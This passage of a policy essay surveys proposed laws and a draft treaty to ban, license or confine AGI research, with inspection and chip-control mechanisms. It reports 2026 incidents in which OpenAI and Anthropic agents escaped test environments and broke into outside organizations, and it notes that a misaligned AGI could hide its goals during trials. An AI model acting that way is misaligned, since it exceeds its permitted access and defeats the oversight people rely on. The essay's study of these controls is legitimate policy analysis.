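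The bill is meant to protect humans rather than machines. Sherman compares the arrival of advanced AI to the arrival of our ancestors among the Neanderthals. His list combines traits that can occur separately. A computer virus copies itself without being aware of anything, and an animal can suffer without ambition. Still, better methods for detecting self-awareness would help someone who wanted to prevent suffering in AI systems.

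A related proposal shows how broadly a limit based on self-awareness could apply. Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed extending a definition in a House bill to any AI process that "may possess" certain traits, including the capacity to "maintain and use an internal model of itself over time". The bakery's purchasing agent in the flour example might qualify if it kept a record of its past mistakes and used it to decide when to ask a human for help, which is a feature customers would want. Another Sherman amendment from the same day would only express Congress's view that the government should work with AI companies on research to control self-awareness and related traits.

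### Drawing a line without a test

The biggest problem for any ban on conscious AI is that experts disagree about which systems it would cover. Mark Solms and Anil Seth, two neuroscientists whom Butlin and Lappas discuss, both think that the brain's constant predictions about the body and the world are important to consciousness. Solms believes that a machine that maintained itself and balanced several needs by making such predictions would be conscious, but Seth thinks that consciousness probably requires life. Whether such a machine was legal would therefore depend on which of them a court believed.

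Asking a language model whether it has feelings would not settle the question, because it learns from what humans have written about their feelings and can produce a convincing report either way.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) separates objections that leave digital consciousness possible from those that would make it impractical or strictly impossible. A legislator needs to know which kind of objection a "skeptical" expert has in mind. A ban would have drawbacks and no benefits if digital consciousness is impossible, but a narrow ban could still be a sensible precaution if it is merely unlikely with present methods.

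Metzinger argues for a moratorium because there is no test for consciousness. We would not let a company release a chemical just because nobody knew how to measure its toxicity. The argument is persuasive for projects that aim to create consciousness, because their developers cannot give a good account of how they would treat the result. It is less persuasive for AI in general, where stopping would mean giving up medical and scientific benefits because of a risk nobody can estimate.

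The other serious objection is that a ban could stop the research needed to decide more accurately what to ban. Metzinger wants more funding for research on consciousness and suffering alongside the moratorium. Much of this research needs no conscious machine, because scientists can study humans and animals, and philosophers can work on theory. But he admits that it might itself lead to the first artificial suffering, and that cruel people could misuse a good theory of how suffering works. Butlin and Lappas think substantial progress will probably require building experimental systems.

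A law could treat experiments that might create conscious AI like experiments on animals. Researchers would have to show an ethics committee that a simpler system would not answer their question, run as few copies as possible for as short a time as possible, and change the procedure to reduce possible suffering. The committee would need to decide only whether the chance that the system was conscious was serious enough to justify precautions, not whether it was conscious. These rules would cover deliberate experiments well, but they would do much less about a company that created consciousness by accident, unless the law also required outside assessments of the largest models.

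### Public support and the absence of legislation

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, surveyed a total of 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023 and asked about a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI. In 2023, 69% supported banning sentient AI, and opposition to building such systems had grown since 2021. A smaller share, 38%, supported legal rights for sentient AI.

One in five respondents in 2023 thought that some AI systems were already sentient. If they were right, a ban on sentient AI would affect existing products, and it is unclear how many of its supporters would accept losing a chatbot they used every day. The survey also predates most of the agents now on the market.

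No legislature appears to have banned AI development, or required a license for it, because the system might be conscious. Ohio's bill would declare AI nonsentient without limiting what anyone may build. A state that had adopted such a declaration would struggle to justify restricting research into sentient AI.

Metzinger served from 2018 to 2020 on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. He reports that the group deliberately removed mentions of the risk of artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing long-term risks would hurt their marketing. He concluded that scientists could not rely on governments or large AI companies to deal with the problem and would have to work out a solution themselves.

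## Lines of research that would be licensed or banned

Metzinger wants to stop research because machines might suffer. Most proposals to restrict AI research aim to protect humans instead. They range from a permit for developers to a treaty that would ban some kinds of computer science in every member country.

### China's proposed negative list

In August 2023, scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a Model AI Law for China. Version 3.0 followed in 2025. Like the Chinese draft with an article on AGI, the Model AI Law is a suggestion with no legal force. It would regulate AI mainly through a negative list, a published list of activities that need a permit. All other activities would be unrestricted or require only registration.

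The scholars left the list to a national AI authority, which would update it regularly. The authority would consider how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how badly national security, the public interest or people's rights would suffer if someone attacked or misused it. A company would need a permit from the authority to develop or offer a listed product or service. For any other product or service, the company would only have to register.

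The permit covers development as well as sale, so an authority that listed AGI could require a laboratory to get permission before starting work, even if the laboratory never meant to sell the result. The list would also give other developers some certainty, because a firm that makes translation software could check that translation isn't on it and continue working.

A negative list has the drawback of allowing whatever officials have not thought of. A new training method might make AI far more capable without being a product or service, and the authority might learn of it only when a company registered something built with it.

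### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Under the ban, as Reason describes it, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the bill's precursor traits. The ban on funding would apply to investors and lenders. Deployment includes use inside a company, so a laboratory could not keep a banned system for its own research.

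The pause would apply to other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules. Congress can set up a department fairly quickly (the Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it), but writing technical rules usually takes much longer. The length of the pause would therefore depend on who ran the department, since an administration that disliked AI could delay the rules for years and one that liked it could issue weak rules to end the pause. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so his appointees would probably want to end the pause quickly.

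According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Removing a capability is difficult because a developer can train a model to refuse a task without knowing whether the model could still do it. Destroying a superintelligence could be even harder, because officials might arrive too late to stop a system capable of disempowering humanity.

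People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo explains as being forced to shut down and legally dissolved. This would give shareholders a strong reason to find out what their company was building. But prosecutors may hesitate to dissolve a company that millions of people rely on, so the department would also need smaller penalties for smaller violations.

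The best argument for the bill comes from the companies' own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. A company that pauses alone loses customers to those that continue, and a law that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage. Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and this may be part of the reason.

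Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true of any safety license, and it is the right approach for harm that nobody could pay for afterwards. The objection is stronger against the list of precursor traits, because that list covers systems that companies already use. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

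The bill is unlikely to pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027. It would then lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Bills aimed at AI that improves AI

In November 2026, Casar said on a podcast that a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which does not define recursive self-improvement.

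Even a narrow bill banning automated AI research would have to define it. Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop most of their work. If the ban covered only fully automated research, a company could comply by having a person approve each day's results without reading them. A useful definition would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, such as whether to begin a large training run.

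Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has a broader plan, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC in September, before introducing it. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that, without human involvement, change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. An inspector could detect a change to shutdown controls more easily than self-improvement, because a log might show that a model had edited the code. Both bans would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity, so they would work as a license with a very demanding first condition.

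The agency would license both training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it directly. Employees who disabled a kill switch, a containment system or the logs would face criminal penalties. This seems easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, since a jury can decide whether an engineer turned off a log without deciding how intelligent the model was. The drafters would need an exception for tests and repairs, or the engineers who maintain the safeguards would be most at risk of prosecution.

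Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two related bills that California legislators introduced in December 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. The state's emergency services office could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

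State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk reduction, research and development, and serving customers. The emergency services office could limit the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for risk reduction, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research.

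SB 27 is the most practical of these bills, because officials could slow self-improvement without first proving that it was happening. But if the state capped research at a percentage of a company's chips, the company could comply without slowing its research. A company that uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for research could meet a 40% cap by moving 20,000 chips to other work, or by buying 50,000 more chips for its customers. A limit on the amount of computing power used for research would rule out the second option. Officials would also have to decide how to count an experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable.

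Federal law could override both Californian bills. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would pre-empt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

### A treaty that limits training

None of these bills would bind developers abroad. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Khanna also consulted. The institute believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until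 developers could build it safely.

The treaty is mainly about superintelligence, but it would also stop the kind of AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. Its limits depend on the amount of computation used in training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval, and inspectors could monitor the training.
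- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train freely.

People could continue to use models that existed before the treaty, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The treaty's ban on training would start at a tenth of the computation that triggers extra duties in the EU. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly three times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low because one set too high could be catastrophic.

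For a run that needed approval, the developer would show all its code and training data to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be at the training site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on a published list. Unlike under the Chinese model law, a new technique would be forbidden until the office had approved it.

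Inspectors from either country could refuse approval, so the United States could block a harmless Chinese model to protect an American competitor, and China could do the same. The risk of retaliation would give both some reason for restraint, but a developer caught up in a trade dispute might wait a long time.

The head of the office could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other activities that seemed safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. The protein-design model ESM3, which was trained with about that much compute, might need one. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

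The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any development that breaks the training limits without authorization as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector would have to prove only how much computation a developer used.

### Why the treaty restricts research too

A limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty began would take 10^24 / 3^t FLOP after t years.

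The table shows how quickly this adds up. Its third column uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that sixteen H100s, high-end AI chips made by Nvidia, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

| Years after the treaty begins | Computation for the same ability | Time on sixteen H100s | Status under the original limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | Nearly two years | At the limit of the ban |
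| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | About eleven weeks | Needs approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | About nine days | Needs approval, but only just |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | About three days | Free |

The treaty would let no one keep more computing power than sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so after five years a small company could legally train, in three days, a model at least as capable as any that a laboratory could legally have trained when the treaty began.

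The coalition could respond by lowering its limits, and in an emergency the head of the technical office could lower them immediately for up to thirty days. But to keep up with a threefold improvement each year, the coalition would have to keep lowering them and would eventually be monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. With one more jump of that size, the model in the table would fall under the approval threshold in about two and a half years instead of a little over four. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computation that the treaty's limits would never apply to it.

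The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Some of the most important improvements help much more at large scale, so researchers limited to small experiments might miss them. In that case, the treaty's limits on training would slow progress by themselves. But researchers also have more help from AI than they did when the trend was measured.

For these reasons the treaty also restricts research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making the research illegal would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a model would take more than 40 years to fall from the ban limit to the approval threshold, instead of about four. The guess is speculative, and progress may not be proportional to effort, but it shows why a research ban could be useful even if some people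 broke it.

### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII of the treaty covers research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This restricted research includes:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs;
- ways to spread training across many small sites, or otherwise to evade the training limits;
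- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical office would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research within their borders. They also could not help with it elsewhere by funding, publishing or teaching it.

The treaty exempts and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks, if it doesn't advance general abilities. A hospital, for example, could keep improving software that reads X-rays.

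But suppose the hospital's engineers find a way to train their software with half the usual computation, and the method also works on language models. Their exempt research has now produced a restricted result. The treaty would require each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. By reporting theirs, the engineers might escape punishment, but they might be unable to publish the method or even use it. A researcher can't know in advance whether this will happen, because the exemption depends partly on what the research discovers.

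Research on AI safety is also hard to classify. Training models on human feedback began largely as a way to make them follow human intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular products. A treaty that treated such work as capability research would block some of the progress needed to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems. They would have to build that record on old models and small new ones, and their results might not hold for a much more capable AGI.

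### How inspectors would check

Scher's 2026 paper catalogs 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research. He doesn't recommend all of them, and some would need years of development.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews with researchers, sting operations |
| Declared organizations | 12 | AI that reviews code, resident auditors, approval of research plans |
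| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, monitoring what people use models for |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Preventing AI that could automate AI research, guarding training methods |

Chips are the easiest thing to inspect, but inspecting them would miss some of the research. Scher reports that Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, studied the innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The treaty lets anyone keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. Researchers could therefore have made about half of these innovations on unmonitored hardware, even if inspectors had a perfect register of every larger group of chips.

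However, a laboratory would usually have to test such a discovery at a larger scale before using it in a powerful model. Suppose a team secretly invents a better training method on eight chips, then rents time in a monitored data center for a run of 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would compare its code with the list of approved techniques and find the unfamiliar method. The team could avoid this check only by training in a secret data center or keeping the run below 10^22 FLOP. For this reason, Scher considers the code check one of the most valuable mechanisms and secret data centers the hardest problem.

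The other way to find illegal research is through the people who work on AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them, track where they work and pay them to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty also offers asylum to people working under a dictatorship and their families. Any employee of a secret project with 300 staff could report it, though a project with three might stay hidden.

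Countries could also make permitted research more attractive. In 1994 the United States and other governments set up a center that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. Giving similar work to AI researchers who lost their jobs under the treaty would, in many cases, be easier than monitoring them.

Declared organizations would have less privacy. An AI system could read all their code and report only whether it contained restricted research, which would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would. But inspectors would have to know that the organization had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Full-time auditors could help, like the resident inspectors the US government has stationed at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

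The treaty's procedure for inspecting suspicious sites has a serious weakness. A country must open a site within 24 hours, but only after the coalition's Executive Council has agreed by consensus. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat, and each could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Scher's catalog mentions a better model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although no country has yet requested one.

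### When AI does the research

Most of these methods assume that human researchers are necessary. If AI can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. It could run many copies of that model, which would have no families to protect and could not collect rewards.

The treaty controls training much more tightly than inference, the running of a trained model. Scher and colleagues justified this by noting that the models of August 2025 were not clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if a model could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

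That condition now seems to hold, judging by how much AI has already sped up Anthropic's research. The draft treaty is therefore too weak by its own rationale, because it would let people keep using existing models, some of which could help with the research it prohibits.

Scher describes two possible stronger controls. Software could check what users ask a model and what it answers, and flag any restricted research. Chips could also be limited to running approved models, but similar technology for protecting films and music has a poor record. Neither control would work on hidden chips, and because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to find almost every cluster in the world. A government could start with the companies that run large services, which already screen for some dangerous uses, but it would be reading many private conversations.

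### Nuclear secrecy and free speech

Scher and colleagues use US nuclear secrecy law as a precedent for treating some AI discoveries as restricted by default. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides otherwise. This "born secret" doctrine applies even to information that a private citizen works out alone, without ever seeing a government document.

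The precedent is weaker than it looks because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for several months, but the government dropped the case before the question was settled, after a newspaper published similar information. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is unresolved. The case also showed how hard it is to keep an idea secret once people outside the government can work it out.

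A ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend in court than a ban on publishing hydrogen bomb research, because far more people work on AI and most of what they write has peaceful uses. American courts very rarely let the government block publication in advance, and a treaty could not override the Constitution. A limit on training would be much safer legally, because running 20,000 chips for a month is conduct rather than speech, even if its purpose is to produce a system that writes.

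Congress could start with less direct measures, such as refusing to fund the research, though private companies pay for most frontier work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can already bar patent applicants from disclosing or using inventions that affect national security. Export law can require a license before an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee. The government also used export law to restrict encryption until 1996, but strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

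Under these measures, researchers could still publish a great deal, and each published improvement would make the limits on training less effective. A country with strong speech protections may have to accept a weaker research ban than the treaty requires and rely more on controlling chips.

### Asilomar and vague boundaries

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed on voluntary guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA that contained toxin genes. American officials based rules on these guidelines and later relaxed those rules, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

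The Asilomar rules were easy to follow because they named particular materials, and a biologist generally knows whether a gene produces a toxin. The treaty defines much of the research it restricts by effects, such as a "significant" increase in capability, which an AI researcher may discover only at the end of an experiment. Many of the biologists also depended on government grants, while AI companies have investors who expect a return, and an AI version of Asilomar would mean those companies giving up their main business.

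Scher and colleagues address vagueness by having an office answer questions and update the categories. Scher's catalog would also require high-risk organizations to submit their plans in advance, which would prevent most accidental violations. He admits that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict, so the office would sometimes approve a project that turned out to be dangerous.

An answer from an office helps a company with lawyers more than it helps a graduate student. Each country would set its own penalties, which could include prison. It would be fairer to prosecute people only for researching methods on a published list. Countries could use the broad standard for a duty to report, so that someone who made a dangerous discovery by accident would have to disclose it but would not have committed a crime by making it.

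### Surveillance and lost benefits

A government that tracked researchers, read their code and asked their colleagues to inform on them could use the same powers against its critics. Scher warns that governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower programs pose little risk of this, while other methods would need extremely careful safeguards.

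Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That would be a good reason to accept some surveillance if superintelligence is close, but a much weaker one if it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin immediately. Governments could limit the intrusion by monitoring companies and large data centers before individuals.

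The treaty would also prevent many benefits. People could keep using present models, and specialized systems could improve, but general assistants that help doctors, engineers and teachers would stay about as good as they were when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable.

The case for a long halt depends on having a good plan for using the time to reduce the danger. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and researchers use the extra time to halve it. The expected gain is equivalent to saving about 400 million lives today, which would justify very large economic losses. If the danger is still 10% when the halt ends, the world has gained only the delay.

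A shorter pause might be enough if AI could solve the alignment problem itself. Scher and colleagues think relying on this would be a gamble, because an early AGI might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and a more capable one might be misaligned and unwilling to help. They also reject waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and every year of delay leaves more chips for inspectors to find.

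### Countries outside the treaty

Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues believe it would not survive a single misaligned superintelligence. Their treaty therefore has to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which they modeled it.

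Under the proposed treaty, members would keep their access to AI chips and everyone else would be denied it. Few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so an embargo could work well at first. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to disrupt the project. The proposal compares these measures to past interventions against weapons programs, some of which involved military force. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centers could start the kind of war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

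An embargo would also become less effective as training methods improved. Countries outside the treaty would have no duty to restrict research, and their scientists could make many discoveries with a few chips. If those discoveries became public, they would also help violators inside the treaty. This makes it important for every country with skilled AI researchers to join, including those with few chips.

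Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in an agreement of this kind, and in September 2026 Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding restrictions in stages. Also in September 2026, Khanna asked Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which is closer to that first stage.

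## Zones and facilities where AGI work would be allowed, confined or excluded

The draft treaty against superintelligence limits how much computation a developer may use. Inspectors can enforce that limit only if they know where the chips are, so the treaty also restricts where people may do the work. Other laws and proposals set apart a district, a building or a trial to relax the ordinary rules inside it, to allow dangerous work only inside it, or to keep the work out.

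### Japan's robot zones

Japan has relaxed its rules for robots in selected places since 2003, when the government approved a special zone in Fukuoka. Researchers needed police permission to test a walking robot on a public street, and the zone made that permission easier to get. Waseda University tested two walking robots there, a humanoid called WABIAN-2R and a two-legged machine called WL-16RII that can carry a person. Tsukuba later set up a zone where people could ride Segways and similar devices on sidewalks.

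Japan has since revised its traffic laws to let self-driving delivery robots use streets across the country from April 2023, according to The Star's *Japan rolls out 'humble and lovable' delivery robots* (2023). The robots can go no faster than 6 kilometers an hour, and their operators notify the local authorities instead of applying for a permit.

Japan still uses test districts for less familiar machines. eWeek's *Tokyo Plans Robot City Testbed in Meguro Ward* describes a planned neighborhood with humanoid robots, drone deliveries and AI-supported health monitoring. Robots there would have to deal with crowded paths and people who "do not move like test subjects". Toyota already runs Woven City, an experimental town near Mount Fuji where companies can study such systems.

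A zone suits a delivery robot because the robot is in one place at a time and moves at walking pace. If it fails, anyone it hurts is nearby, and its operator can go and pick it up. An AI agent with an internet connection that is being tested in Fukuoka could damage a company in Texas, so people outside the zone would also be at risk.

### Regulatory sandboxes in Europe and the United States

The EU's version of a test zone is legal rather than geographical. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI, alone or shared with other states. The original deadline was August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved it to August 2, 2027.

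A company enters a regulatory sandbox by agreeing on a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system there for a limited time before putting it on the market. Officials advise the company and supervise any tests in real-world conditions. They can suspend a test, and can end the company's participation if there is no effective way to reduce a serious risk. The company receives an exit report, which regulators must count in its favor when they assess the finished product.

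The main benefit for the company is that it cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It is still liable to anyone it harms. If the bakery's purchasing software crushed the furniture maker's stock during a sandbox trial, the furniture maker could sue under national law. Delaware's sandbox for AI-run companies would protect victims less, because it would shield the owner.

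The 2026 regulation also allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, to open an EU-wide sandbox. The sandbox would cover, among others, products whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. An AGI sold by its own developer would probably be covered. But the AI Office doesn't have to open the sandbox, and smaller companies would have priority if it did. The office's staff is also small, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*.

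American sandbox bills would go further by letting officials waive rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder an AI product. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Texas already has a sandbox that lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months.

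ChatGPT is only four years old, so a ten-year waiver that officials granted for one model could end up covering several later generations with quite different abilities. Letting a waiver lapse whenever the company replaced the underlying model would be safer, but a nuisance for companies that update their models every few months.

A more basic weakness of sandboxes is that a misaligned AGI could hide its goals during the trial and receive a favorable exit report. Sandboxes show officials how a product fails in ordinary use, which is what they need to know about a loan-scoring program or a delivery robot, but not all they need to know about an AGI.

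### Agents that left their test environments

To engineers, a "sandbox" is an isolated environment that stops a program from reaching anything outside it, which is almost the opposite of a regulatory sandbox. In 2026, agents at two leading companies got out of their isolated environments. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

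Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the Commission gained its powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines days after the first reported attack. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Constantin, the requests to leading developers cover, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

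In early December, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, quotes Article 2(8) of the Act in its analysis. That article exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach, but there are at least three counterarguments.

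- People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company with powerful models on the European market has to assess and reduce the risks they pose, and the Commission could argue that this includes how the company handles them in its laboratory.
- Apollo Research argues that the Act may apply once a company deploys a system internally. An agent that writes a company's code every day is arguably in service, even if no customer can buy it. For work done in California, the Commission would also need a link to Europe, such as staff in the EU who use the agent's output.
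- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The OpenAI agents did end up outside, but breaking into Hugging Face was hardly their intended purpose.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which summarizes a paper by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), warns that the unclear meaning of real-world testing could create loopholes, while a strict reading could hinder legitimate research.

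The lawyers seem to be right about a model that a company has never released and uses only in tests. The Commission has a better case if the company has already released the model or uses it for everyday work. For AGI, this line is unfortunate, because a developer knows least about a system's abilities during the first tests. The EU could keep the exemption for testing and still require the developer of a very capable model to meet containment standards and report any escape. A university that tests a small model on its own computers would be unaffected.

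### Sites where powerful chips must stay

The draft treaty would allow no more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. The owner of a larger group would have to move the chips to a monitored facility or register the building that houses them.

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors start by determining whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. At first, this would require continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could do more of the checking, so inspectors could visit less often and owners could use the chips for more purposes.

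Governments would first have to find the chips. They could trace sales records, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual electricity consumption and use their intelligence agencies. Voluntary disclosure would not work, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Tracking only new chips until they outnumbered the old ones would not be enough either, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's total that is.

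Hiding enough chips for a banned training run may not be very hard. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a hundred hidden groups of sixteen H100s would cost about $50 million and could together perform 10^24 operations, the threshold for the treaty's ban on training, in about a week. Training one model across a hundred sites is slower and more difficult than training it in one building, and the treaty would restrict research on better ways to do it.

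A country could also expel the inspectors from a monitored site. With 100,000 H100s, it could at the same rate complete a training run a hundred times larger than the treaty allows in about eleven days, leaving other countries very little time to react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue using present AI systems.

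Keep the Future Human suggests building the boundary into the chips themselves. Many phones already refuse to run software that their maker hasn't approved, and AI chips could have similar features:

- A chip could report its location and shut down if someone moved it.
- It could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of any group.
- It could run for a set amount of computation and then stop until a regulator sent a new permission.

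Aguirre thinks that the chips already contain the hardware for a first version, and that a handful of large companies could do most of the verification without intrusive surveillance. But Scher and colleagues consider remote checks immature and expect owners to get around them if nobody knows where the chips are, for example by never installing the update that switches the checks on. They are probably right about the chips that companies have already bought. Aguirre's plan looks better for future chips, since manufacturers could build in the controls before selling them.

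### Hogarth's island and a single world laboratory

Monitored chip sites would prevent anyone from building AGI while the treaty lasted. Two proposals from 2023 would let a small group of people keep building it in one place.

In an essay for the *Financial Times*, Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, described an "island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks where researchers could try to build what he called God-like AI. Attempts to build it anywhere else would be illegal. A system could leave the island for commercial use only once it was provably safe.

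Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly fund it, share the benefits, and enforce a ban on developing advanced AI anywhere else. Companies could still build narrow systems.

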